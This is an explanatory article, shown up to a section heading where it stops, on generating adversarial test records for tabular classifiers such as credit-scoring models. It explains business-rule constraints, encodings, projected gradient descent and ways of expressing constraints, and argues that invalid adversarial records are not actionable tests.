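# Adversarial test records for tabular data: why business rules decide whether a test input is usable, and how to generate valid ones

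## Tabular records, classifiers and adversarial examples

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet or database. Each row, or record, describes one case, such as a loan application or a card payment, and each column holds one field. Banks, hospitals and network operators use such tables to train classifiers, which are programs that take in a record and output a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". An adversarial example is a record that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it even though it labels the original correctly.

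Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with images, and work on tables is fairly young. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 relevant studies in their systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. They credit Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) with first drawing attention to the problem in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. In that paper's scenario, a bank customer enters false information to get a model to accept a loan application it would otherwise reject. When methods developed for images are applied to tables, the altered records may break rules that the fields of a real record obey.

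### The running example

A borrower applies for a loan of 10,000 at 1% interest a month, repaid in 36 equal monthly instalments of 332.14. The record also lists 9 open credit accounts and 10 accounts in total, counting closed ones.

The instalment follows from the other loan terms. The present values of all the instalments have to add up to the loan, so with loan amount L, monthly rate R, term T and instalment I,

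L = I/(1 + R) + I/(1 + R)² + … + I/(1 + R)^T.

Summing this geometric series and solving for I gives the amortisation formula:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

In the example, 1.01^36 is 1.43077. The numerator is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 = 143.077 and the denominator is 0.43077, so the instalment is 332.14. In the first month, 100 of that pays interest and 232.14 reduces the debt. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula as a rule for public data from Lending Club, a US online lender. If the loan amount changes to 9,900, the instalment must change to 328.82 as well, or the record describes a loan that nobody could have taken out.

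A condition like this, which every real record in the domain meets, is called a constraint or business rule. Another is that the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. A record that satisfies every stated constraint is valid, or "feasible" in many papers. The next section classifies the ways a record can be invalid.

### From a record to a feature vector

Software converts the application into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and passes it to the classifier. Each number in the list is a feature.

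Amounts, rates and counts come in different units, so developers usually rescale them. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the training data and divides by the range. If loan amounts in the training data run from 1,000 to 40,000, the example's 10,000 becomes 9,000/39,000, or 0.231. If open accounts run from 0 to 50 and total accounts from 0 to 100, the borrower's 9 and 10 become 0.18 and 0.10. The scaled number for open accounts is larger than the one for total accounts, even though the record is valid. Anyone checking the rule must first undo the scaling or rewrite the rule to match it.

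Other fields hold categories with no natural order. If a developer coded home ownership as 1 for renting, 2 for a mortgage and 3 for owning outright, the numbers would wrongly place a mortgage halfway between the other two. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own feature, so that a borrower with a mortgage becomes (0, 1, 0). Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks trained on tables, state that in a proper code every entry is 0 or 1 and exactly one entry is 1. In early work, Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data and treated whole-number features as continuous.

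A third group of features does not appear on the application form. A lender might divide open accounts by total accounts, which gives 0.9 for the example, and pass the ratio to the model along with both counts. Real systems derive many more features. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues studied the model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses to screen overdraft requests. The model draws on a dozen sources and represents each request by 46 features, many of which consolidate the customer's history. A confidentiality agreement kept the real features out of the paper, so they gave a stand-in of similar complexity, an indebtedness rate that divides monthly credit repayments by monthly income. They judged that only 16 of the 46 features were mutable, meaning that an attacker could change them.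 The other 30 include the bank's own risk rating and everything aggregated over time.

The person who fills in the form may not know that the computed features exist. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for the robustness of tabular neural networks, describes a system that adds these features internally, checks the result against the constraints and quarantines any input that violates one.

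Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues write the whole conversion as a function φ from real objects to points in [0, 1]^n, where n is the number of features. In their version of the Lending Club data, cleaning and one-hot encoding turned 151 raw columns into 47 features. Every real application maps to a point in this 47-dimensional cube, but most points in the cube correspond to no application because they have fractional categories and mismatched instalments.

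The classifier computes a score h(x), such as a probability of default, from the feature vector x and compares the score with a threshold to produce the label f(x). Neural networks compute the score with smooth or nearly smooth operations, so an attacker who knows the network can calculate how a tiny change in each feature would change the score. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, have scores that jump at certain feature values and stay flat in between. This difference matters for attack methods because tree models often perform better than neural networks on tabular data, and lenders use them. The bank's overdraft model is a random forest of 500 trees with 80% accuracy on its test data.

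### The definition without constraints

Let x be a feature vector with true label y, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so f(x) = y. In the standard definition, which Dyrmishi and colleagues take over from image research, a vector x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the change. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p determines how distance is measured. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single feature. Some papers use p = 0 for the number of features changed. Ghamizi and colleagues express the same idea as a minimisation, seeking the vector closest to x among all those in the unit cube with the opposite label, but neither version includes business rules.

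How much change a budget permits depends on the encoding. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues allowed a straight-line distance of 0.2, where the greatest possible distance between two vectors is √47, or about 6.86. On the scale assumed above, an attack that used the whole 0.2 on the loan amount could still move it by 7,800. Switching completely from one category to another changes two entries by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41, so the budget, taken at face value, forbids it.

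Several authors have therefore measured changes to a record differently. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide the change in each ordered feature by that feature's range before taking the maximum, and also try to limit the number of features changed. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, combines straight-line distance on numerical features with a count of differing positions on categorical ones, where a switch of category counts as 2. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) departs further from the image definition, arguing that a tabular attack should be limited mainly by what the change costs the attacker rather than by how similar the two records look. None of these measures by itself makes the instalment agree with the loan.

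### Access to the model, and projected gradient descent

The way an attacker searches for x′ depends on what they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the system and is commonly assumed to know the feature representation. NIST considers this assumption important in fields such as finance, where a separate step extracts the features before training.

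An attacker without access to the model's internals can submit records and adjust them according to the score or label the model returns. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate, a stand-in model they can inspect freely, on similar data. They then find adversarial examples for the surrogate and submit them to the real system, which the examples may also fool. A neural surrogate is also one way to apply gradient methods to a random forest, which has no useful gradient.

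The best-known white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. It starts at x, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats the update

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign( ∇ₓ Loss(θ, xᵏ, y) ) ).

The loss increases as the model, with parameters θ, assigns less probability to the true label y. Training changes θ to lower the loss, whereas PGD keeps θ fixed and changes the input to raise it. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each feature. Because the sign function drops the gradient's magnitude, every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point inside the budget. These steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the predicted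 label changes.

Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that this simple procedure is strong. They took test images of handwritten digits and small photographs, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But in their setting every point within the budget was an acceptable input, which is not true of tabular data.

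A single step on the running example shows the problem. Suppose α is 0.01, instalments in the training data range from 0 to 2,000, and the rate and term are fixed. Suppose also that the gradient is positive for open accounts and negative for the other three features.

| Field | Original value | Scaled value | Scaled value after one step | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 | 0.231 | 0.221 | 9,610 |
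| Instalment | 332.14 | 0.166 | 0.156 | 312.14 |
| Open accounts | 9 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 9.5 |
| Total accounts | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9 |

A loan of 9,610 on these terms should have an instalment of 319.19, and a borrower with 9 accounts cannot have 9.5 open ones. PGD changed the four features independently because nothing in its update connects them. Unlike plain PGD, later variants add the constraints to the loss or repair the record as they run.

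### Why images hide the problem

The same step applied to a photograph makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, and the result is still a photograph. Any grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255 is a picture of some kind, so an image attack only has to round its values and keep them in that range. Ghamizi and colleagues note that image researchers generally assume a small distance guarantees that the altered picture looks like the original and is therefore a valid image.

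On images, the budget therefore keeps the input possible and the old label correct. A picture of a cat with faint noise on it is still a picture of a cat. In a table, a small distance guarantees neither. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the case of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field differs, but a model that now rejects the application may well be right.

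People are also worse at checking records than pictures. Ballet and colleagues point out that most people can tell what an image shows and whether someone has tampered with it, while judging a record takes an expert, who will check some fields more closely than others. Their attack therefore makes its larger changes in fields an expert is likely to ignore, such as the number of pets. They also acknowledge that numerical distance is an imperfect measure of similarity for images, since a slightly rotated photograph can look the same to a person but be far from the original by the usual measure. But the rotated image is still a possible photograph, so image research could make a lot of progress without asking whether its test inputs could exist.

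### Simulating an attacker and testing software

People generate adversarial records for two purposes. One is to find out what a dishonest applicant or fraudster could achieve. Such a test must change only mutable features and assume no more access than that person would have. The borrower in the example can ask for a smaller loan but cannot set the interest rate. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore froze the 19 features that Lending Club controls. A valid record is reachable if the assumed person could produce it by changing only mutable features.

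The other purpose is ordinary software testing before release, where no attacker is involved. The tester wants to know whether the classifier makes mistakes on records close to ones it gets right, and can use everything the developer knows. White-box access, which few real attackers have, is natural for this work, and NIST gives worst-case testing as a main reason for analysing white-box attacks. The tester may also change features that no applicant controls. Our borrower cannot change the interest rate to 1.1% a month, but the next customer may be offered a loan at that rate, with an instalment of 337.90, and the model should handle it correctly. Such a record must be valid, but it need not be reachable from the first borrower's application.

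One study can serve both purposes. Ghamizi and colleagues started from a security threat in which a third party modifies the requested credit and the customer's profile so that the bank's system accepts overdrafts it should refuse. They then used the generated records as test inputs and retrained the model on them.

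## The kinds of invalid record

Simulated attackers and software testers both need valid records, so both must know which rules a record can break. Ben-Tov and colleagues separate structure constraints, which govern a field's permitted values and encoding, from relation constraints, which tie fields or records together. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) divide the relations within a record into equations, linear inequalities and logical dependencies. The kind of rule affects how a tester can detect a violation and how often an attack will cause one.

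### Faults in a single field

The loan in the running example has a term of 36 months. If an attack changes the term to 36.4, the record is invalid because lenders count terms in whole months. If this lender offers only 36 and 60 months, a term of 37 is invalid too. A negative loan amount is out of range, and an instalment of 332.1431 is too precise, since nobody can pay a fraction of a cent.

A record can have a fault of this kind and still satisfy every equation. With a term of 36.4 months, the amortisation formula gives an instalment of 329.11. A record with those two values passes the check on the instalment, so the tester needs a separate check on the term.

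A record is also invalid if it mixes categories that exclude each other. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, gives the example of a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In the running record, the code for home ownership is (0, 1, 0), meaning a mortgage. An attack might change it to (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is meaningless because the form offers three boxes and the borrower ticks one.

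AURORA, a tool by Silva and colleagues, checks for fractional entries like these, codes with several active categories, such as (0, 1, 1), and codes with none, (0, 0, 0). The all-zero code is sometimes legitimate, because developers may leave one category out of the input columns, and a borrower in that category then has zeros in all the others. AURORA counts every all-zero code as invalid because an attack method cannot distinguish legitimate ones from invalid ones. If a tester's encoding omits a category, AURORA would therefore mark some valid records as invalid.

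### Faults between fields

Suppose an attack raises a borrower's number of open accounts from 9 to 12 but leaves the total number of accounts at 10. Each value is common on its own, but together they break the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. With a total of 10, any number of open accounts from 0 to 10 satisfies this inequality, so a checker can use it to detect the error but not to determine the correct value.

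An equation leaves no such choice. If the loan amount rises to 10,500, the instalment should be 348.75. If it stays at 332.14, the borrower will still owe about 715 after the last payment. The mismatch does not show which field is wrong, because putting the amount back to 10,000 or cutting the interest rate to 0.72% a month would also fix the record.

Equations also depend on exactly what a field means. Simonetto and colleagues give the example that the total credit amount must equal the monthly payment times the number of months. For the running loan, that product is 11,957.04, which is the total the borrower will repay, not the 10,000 borrowed. The exact instalment before rounding is 332.1431, so a checker that requires exact equality would reject the original record. Zhao and colleagues allow for this with a numerical tolerance in their equation checks.

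Some fields determine others without any formula. Suppose the application gives the ZIP code 94105, in San Francisco, and the state California. If an attack changes the state to Nevada, the two fields disagree. This breaks a functional dependency, written ZIP → State, which requires any two records with the same ZIP code to have the same state. The instalment is also functionally dependent on the amount, rate and term, but it can be calculated with a formula, whereas the state has to be looked up in a list of ZIP codes.

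Zhao and colleagues use "logical dependency" for a broader class of rules, in which the values of some fields limit another field to several permitted values. In their example, a shop can deliver a paid order for digital goods by email, download or in-app, but not by post. Network data have similar rules. TCP and UDP are the internet's two main transport protocols, and a record of UDP traffic cannot have any of TCP's control flags set (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*).

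### Faults between records

Other faults show up only when you compare rows. Suppose the loan in the running example is numbered 5071, and the table contains another application with the same number from a different borrower. Each application may be sensible on its own, but the loan number is a key, a field that identifies one record, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

Running balances have the same problem. After the first payment the borrower owes 9,767.86. In the second month 97.68 of the payment goes on interest and 234.46 reduces the debt, which leaves 9,533.40. If an attack changes that balance to 9,600 in a table of dates, payments and balances, it still looks ordinary for a loan of this size, and you can only tell it is wrong by comparing it with the previous month's row.

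A refund cannot be dated 3 March if the customer made the purchase on 5 March, and it cannot exist without a purchase. Zhao and colleagues leave such faults out of their scope and check each record separately.

### A grammar for rules within a record

To check rules automatically, a tester has to write them in a form that software can evaluate. Ghamizi and colleagues define a small grammar for this purpose:

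φ := φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | f ⪰ ψ | f ∈ {c₁, …, cₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A rule φ is two rules joined by "and", or a comparison between a feature f and a numerical expression ψ, or a list of the values that a feature may take. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. A numerical expression is a constant c, a feature, or two expressions combined by an operation ⊕, which is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The rule on accounts is then simply

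open accounts ≤ total accounts.

A home ownership code is valid only if each of its three features is 0 or 1 and the mortgage feature equals 1 minus the sum of the other two.

The instalment rule is harder to write because the grammar has no operator for powers. If every loan runs for 36 months, a tester can write (1 + R)³⁶ as a product of 36 factors. If some run for 60 months, the natural rule is "if the term is 36, use this formula, and if it is 60, use that one", but the grammar has no "if". Simonetto and colleagues added "or" in their later version, which allows conditional rules because "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". For instance, they require that a web address containing "http" also contains a slash. Their version can also refer to a feature's value before the attack, so a rule can require that the number of network connections does not fall.

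A suitable encoding can sometimes replace a missing "if". When ZIP codes and states are both one-hot encoded, an ordinary equation can require the feature for California to equal the sum of the features for all Californian ZIP codes. But no encoding of a single row can detect a duplicate loan number, because that requires comparing two records, and in both versions of the grammar every feature in a formula belongs to the same record.

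### Denial constraints

Database researchers have a notation that can. A denial constraint is a list of conditions that must never all hold at once:

∀ t₁, t₂: ¬(P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₖ).

Here t₁ and t₂ are any two records in the table, and each condition P compares a field of one record with another field or with a constant. *HoloClean* (2017), which describes a system for repairing faulty data, gives the rule on ZIP codes as

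∀ t₁, t₂: ¬(t₁.Zip = t₂.Zip ∧ t₁.State ≠ t₂.State).

In words, no two records can have the same ZIP code but different states. Any functional dependency can take this form, and so can a key, which *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (2009) defines as a set of fields that determines all the others.

Denial constraints can express more rules than functional dependencies can. Chu, Ilyas and Papotti observe in *Discovering Denial Constraints* that functional dependencies cannot express many common business rules, such as the rule that an American cannot have a lower salary and a higher tax rate than somebody else in the same state. As a denial constraint, this rule forbids two records with equal states, t₁.Salary < t₂.Salary and t₁.Rate > t₂.Rate. Rules on one record need only one variable. For example, ¬(t.Open > t.Total) prevents open accounts from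 exceeding total accounts, and ¬(t.Term ≠ 36 ∧ t.Term ≠ 60) restricts the term to 36 or 60.

However, the usual form has no arithmetic, so it cannot express the instalment formula. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) adds a separate class, function-based constraints, for values derived from other fields. Without them, a tester can still write down some consequences of the formula, such as that the larger of two loans at the same rate and term must have the larger instalment. A loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 332.14 breaks this rule when compared with the original record. If the attack had also raised the instalment to 340, the record would pass, although 340 is wrong too.

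A denial constraint also cannot require a record to exist. If a table obeys all its denial constraints and somebody deletes a row, the table still obeys them, because deleting a row cannot create a forbidden combination among the rows that remain. But if the deleted row was a purchase, its refund no longer has a matching purchase. *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* notes that even an empty table satisfies every denial constraint. Linking refunds to purchases takes a referential constraint, which *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation* (2019) defines using "for every" and "there exists". In this case, for every refund there exists a purchase with the same identifier.

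| Fault | Can the 2020 grammar express the rule? | Can a denial constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Term of 36.4 months | Yes | Yes |
| Home ownership coded (0, 0.6, 0.4) | Yes | Yes |
| 12 open accounts out of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 332.14 | Yes, at length, for a fixed term | Only some consequences |
| ZIP code and state disagree | Yes, with one-hot codes and a full list | Yes |
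| Two borrowers with the same loan number | No | Yes |
| Balance does not follow from last month's | No | No |
| Refund dated before its purchase | No | Yes |
| Refund without a purchase | No | No |

Neither notation can express the running balance rule, because the rule needs arithmetic and a second record. A developer can get round this by copying last month's balance into each row, which turns the rule into an equation within one record, but the copied figure must then be correct.

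### Rules, policies and regularities

Both notations can express conditions that real records can break. Dyrmishi and colleagues list two examples of dependencies: total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt, and a loan should not exceed a certain percentage of income. The sum is true by definition if the field covers only those debts. The loan limit is company policy, so a manager can make an exception or the company can change it. A statistical regularity is weaker still, since it is only a pattern in past records that nobody enforces.

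A rule is definitional if no truthful record could ever break it. A record should count as invalid only if it breaks a definitional rule.

These categories mix easily, as in the overdraft system at BGL BNP Paribas. Ghamizi and colleagues require the transaction to exceed the customer's balance, which is true of any overdraft by definition. They also treat only amounts above 1,000 currency units as relevant, which is a choice about which tests are worth running. Staff may overrule the model when it rejects an overdraft, but the bank always rejects amounts above a ceiling, which the paper cites as an example of a bound on the data.

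But a customer can request more than the ceiling. Such a request is a valid record, and the ceiling determines only the answer. Leaving these requests out makes sense when simulating a thief, who would gain nothing from them, but testing whether the system enforces the ceiling requires them. If another program blocks them before they reach the model, that program is the one to test.

No definition rules out an applicant with a mortgage and no income. The borrower may have lost a job after taking out the mortgage, or may be living on savings. A lender might refuse a new mortgage to someone without an income, but that would be a policy rather than a definition. The record is also a good test, because any feature that divides repayments by income will divide by zero. If the software crashes there, it has a fault that a constraint requiring positive income would hide.

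A tester needs the field's definition to decide whether a record of a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history is valid. If the field measures how long the person has been borrowing, the record is invalid, since nobody borrows before birth. But the field might instead give the age of the oldest account on the person's credit file. If the credit bureau includes accounts on which someone is only an additional cardholder, a parent's 30-year-old card could appear there, and the record would be valid. The stricter condition that credit history cannot exceed age minus 18 would be wrong for the same reason.

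Lists of constraints often include regularities taken from the data. For Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues set the limits of each feature at the smallest and largest values in the training set. If the largest loan there was 40,000, a loan of 41,000 counts as invalid, although the lender could grant one. These limits keep the attack close to data the model has seen, but they are not business rules. Even textbook rules can have exceptions. The rule on salaries and tax rates ignores marital status, and a single person can face a higher rate than a better-paid married one. The rule that a ZIP code determines the state fails for the few ZIP codes that cover addresses in two states. Zhao and colleagues let their software keep a proposed rule if no more than 0.5% of the records it applies to break it, which allows for errors in the data but also lets in rules with genuine exceptions.

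### Why equations break more often than inequalities

Sheatsley and colleagues attribute much of the problem of invalid records to an assumption from image research that attackers can change features "arbitrarily and independently". The fewer combinations of values a rule allows, the more likely such changes are to break it.

Once an attack has picked a new loan amount, rate and term, the instalment formula allows only one instalment. If the attack draws the instalment from a continuous range, the chance of hitting that exact value is zero. Even with rounding to the cent, an instalment that can move by up to 20 in either direction has 4,001 possible values, of which at most one is correct.

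PGD's fixed steps have the same effect as random moves. In the step worked through earlier, the instalment moved by 20 when the new loan amount required 12.95, so the equation would have failed whichever way the two features moved. One-hot codes break just as easily, because they too must satisfy an exact rule.

The rule on accounts is more forgiving. The running borrower has one closed account, so the record stays within the rule unless open accounts gain more than one on the total. Suppose an attack moves each count independently by a random amount of up to d in either direction, with every amount equally likely and fractions allowed. If the record starts with s closed accounts, and s is no more than 2d, the chance of breaking the rule is

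(2d − s)² / (8d²).

For the borrower in the running example, s is 1. The chance is 12.5% when d is 1 and 28% when d is 2, and it never reaches 50%. For someone with 9 open accounts out of 30, the chance is zero for both values of d.

A record is more likely to be invalid when it has to satisfy many inequalities. If ten independent rules each fail one time in eight, 74% of records break at least one. A gradient attack can break rules more often than chance would, because it keeps pushing open accounts up and total accounts down for as long as this raises the loss.

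Experiments broadly fit this account. When Zeng and colleagues ran a gradient attack on a neural network without enforcing any rules, only 0.1% of the altered Lending Club records were valid. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments with one-hot categories but no instalment formula, the share was zero to three decimal places. Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search, left 38.9% of the Lending Club records valid on the same kind of network, probably because it often left the loan terms unchanged.

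Simonetto and colleagues tried an attack designed for decision trees on several random forests. It produced no acceptable records for Lending Club, but it produced them for 84.23% of the starting records in a dataset of web addresses. The rules for web addresses are conditional or linear; for example, a host name cannot be longer than the whole address. The difference in success may not be due to the rules alone, because an acceptable record also had to stay within the perturbation budget, and some of the Lending Club records may have failed for that reason instead. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules between features, the tree attack produced acceptable records for 79.36% of the starting records, while PGD, run against a neural network, produced none. The tree attack flips individual decisions in a tree and may need to change only a few features, whereas PGD usually changes many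 at once.

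## Why an invalid record is not an actionable test input

An attack that ignores business rules can still fill a test report with records that the model gets wrong. Whether those failures are worth anything depends on what the model's owner can do about them. A failing test input is actionable if it gives the owner grounds to fix the model, add a check or estimate a risk. (The similar phrase "actionable recourse" means something else, namely advice to a rejected applicant on what to change in order to be accepted.)

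Software engineers have had the same problem with static analysis tools, which scan source code for likely bugs without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* lists reasons engineers ignore warnings, such as when a bug is possible in theory but never occurs in practice. Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developers who saw it took no positive action. The term covers correct warnings that nobody understood, but not mistaken ones that led someone to tidy the code. "Actionable", as defined here, depends on what developers have good reason to do rather than what they did, so a failing record can be actionable even if a busy team ignores it.

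### The argument

Suppose the borrower in the running example failed to repay, and the model correctly predicts default. An attack raises the loan amount to 10,500 and leaves the instalment at 332.14, and the model now predicts repayment. The case against using this record as a test has three premises:

1. A failing test is actionable only if it supports a decision about the system.
2. It supports a decision only if the record can reach the model in operation and has a correct answer.
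3. An invalid record cannot reach the model, or has no correct answer, or both.

It follows that an invalid record is not an actionable test input.

The first premise is little more than the definition. The second needs some defence. If a record can never arrive, the model's answer to it costs nothing. A lender whose own software calculates the instalment will never send the model a loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 332.14, so the expected loss from this failure is zero. Changing the model to correct it could even do harm, by altering the answers to real applications. (Whether invalid examples are any use as extra training data is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

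A test also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's. *Eclat* (Pacheco, 2005), a thesis on a tool that generates tests for Java programs, splits a test case into an input and an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the program behaved as expected. Attacks on classifiers usually have no oracle of their own and reuse the original record's label. But in lending, that label records whether the borrower repaid. No 36-month loan of 10,500 at 1% a month has instalments of 332.14, so no borrower has repaid or defaulted on one, and a record describing it has no correct label.

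Ordinary programs often reject inputs they cannot handle. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square root function, which should raise an error if it receives a negative number. A neural network accepts any input of the right shape, so a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. Credit models also score any row with the right number of numerical features, so nothing in a wrong answer shows whether the loan could exist.

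Invalid inputs can also lead a team to stop testing too early. Some teams measure coverage, roughly the share of a neural network's internal behaviour that their tests have exercised. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that three test generation techniques produced many invalid inputs, which could falsely inflate coverage. A team relying on the inflated figure might release a model it had hardly tested on real inputs.

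### Three attacks on a bank's overdraft model

The first evidence for this argument comes from Ghamizi and colleagues' study of BGL BNP Paribas. When a customer's payment exceeds the account balance, the bank's payment engine sends a request to the scoring system, which either approves the overdraft or suggests that an operator reject it. At the time of the study, the scoring system had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months.

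The bank labels an approved request by checking whether the customer repaid on time. For a rejected request, it uses the customer's later transactions to judge whether they would have repaid. It trained its random forest on 275,000 labelled requests, each with 46 features, and kept 125,000 for testing.

Ghamizi and colleagues ran three attacks that ignored the business rules, starting from every test request the model classified correctly. The model was 80% accurate, so this came to about 100,000 requests.

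The first attack flips individual decisions in a tree until the tree's prediction changes. It repeats this on one tree after another until the whole forest's prediction changes.

The other two were PGD and CW2, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a change that flips the label and is small in straight-line distance. Both need gradients, so the researchers ran them on a surrogate neural network they had trained on the same inputs, with the forest's predictions as labels.

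| Attack | Model attacked | Gross success rate | Average distance from the original | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | Random forest | 74.86% | 10.64 | 0.00% |
| PGD | Neural surrogate | 17.30% | 0.10 | 0.00% |
| CW2 | Neural surrogate | 80.00% | 0.37 | 0.00% |

The gross success rate counts every starting record from which the attack flipped the answer, and the valid success rate counts only those from which it produced a valid adversarial example. In the bank's case, none of the successful records obeyed the rules. The researchers call them all false positives because they could not occur in practice, although the gross rates alone suggested a serious problem.

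The paper does not specify whether the rates for PGD and CW2 count the surrogate's errors or the forest's. If they count the surrogate's, the forest may have classified some of these records correctly, and 80.00% would overstate even the gross rate against the bank's real model. The zeros are more reliable, because whether a record breaks the rules does not depend on the model.

The tree attack's records were an average distance of 10.64 from the originals. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definitions, two vectors of 46 features can be at most √46, or about 6.78, apart. Either the attack pushed features outside their ranges or the researchers measured distance on another scale. PGD's records stayed very close to the originals and still broke the rules. Some may have failed only because a derived field was slightly off, but the paper gives no breakdown by rule.

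The forest was vulnerable despite the zeros, since a search method that the same researchers built around the bank's rules found valid adversarial examples. The three attacks gave the bank no usable estimate of its risk, because the gross rates counted impossible requests and the valid rates missed real weaknesses. The forest had also misclassified about 25,000 of the unaltered test requests. These were real, labeled requests, so each was a better starting point for improving the model than any record in the table.

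This result comes from one model at one bank, but Zeng and colleagues similarly found a low share of valid records on public loan data. Maxime Cordy, who worked on the bank study, says in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* that researchers in other fields had run into the same problem.

### Invalid records that do reach the model

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that experts or automated data-quality tools would easily detect records that break the rules, but this is true only if somebody has installed the tools and they work. A lender might calculate instalments itself for applications on its own website but accept a broker's calculations for applications the broker sends. If the broker's software updates the loan amount but not the instalment, the lender receives the impossible record with the loan of 10,500.

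In that case the lender has found a fault worth fixing, but it is in the connection to the broker. The lender can fix it by recalculating the instalment and rejecting any application that doesn't match. It would need this check even if the model had answered correctly, so the misclassification adds almost nothing to the finding. An attack that takes thousands of steps to search for a wrong answer is therefore an inefficient way to discover the missing check.

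The US consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2025), found that a coding error had caused Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, to send lenders inaccurate credit scores and credit attributes. According to CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, Equifax had introduced "test code" into the live environment of a server that ran a scoring model. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, dates the flawed code to March 2022 and says it led to wrong scores for hundreds of thousands of people. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty for this and for its handling of consumers' disputes.

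None of these accounts says that the faulty data broke a validity rule, and much of it may not have. A score of 640 for someone who should have 700 is inaccurate but possible, so a rule checker would accept it. The same investigation also found duplicate entries, which would have been easier to catch. American Banker's *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* reports that the company listed the same credit accounts more than once for over 50,000 consumers. A checker can look for repeated account numbers in a list of accounts, but it has to do so before any software reduces the list to totals. In the totals, duplicating one open account changes a borrower's record from 9 open accounts out of 10 to 10 out of 11, which is still valid.

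Whether invalid records can reach the model depends on the particular system, so the tester has to check by sending invalid records to that system.

### Invalid records that still have a correct answer

An invalid record can still have a correct label. If an attack changes the instalment from 332.14 to 332.15, the record breaks the amortisation formula, but the original label clearly still applies. If the attack instead gives the application a loan number that already belongs to somebody else, the table becomes invalid, but the model doesn't use loan numbers, so its input is unchanged. Any mistake it makes on this record would also occur with an unused loan number. The argument therefore concerns only rules on the fields that the model uses.

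Larger violations are harder to judge. The loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 332.14 could be a garbled version of at least three possible loans, depending on whether the amount, the instalment or the interest rate is wrong. If the borrower has no income and is behind on every other debt, all three would probably end in default, and it seems pedantic to say the invalid record has no answer.

But a tester who can list the possible loans can run the model on those instead. If the model predicts default for all three, the error on the invalid record came from the mismatch between its fields. If the model predicts repayment for one of them, that loan is a valid failing test and can replace the invalid record. The invalid record helped the tester find the failing test, but the valid loan is the evidence for changing the model.

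Validity doesn't guarantee that the old label is right, either. Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge images from five test generators. The judges considered 90% of one generator's altered house-number photographs valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. On average across the five generators, 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label. In the other cases, the classifier's supposed mistake might have been a correct reading of a new digit. Similarly, changing a loan applicant's record from "employed" to "unemployed" can change the correct label, so a tester must check the labels of valid records too.

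### When the rule is wrong

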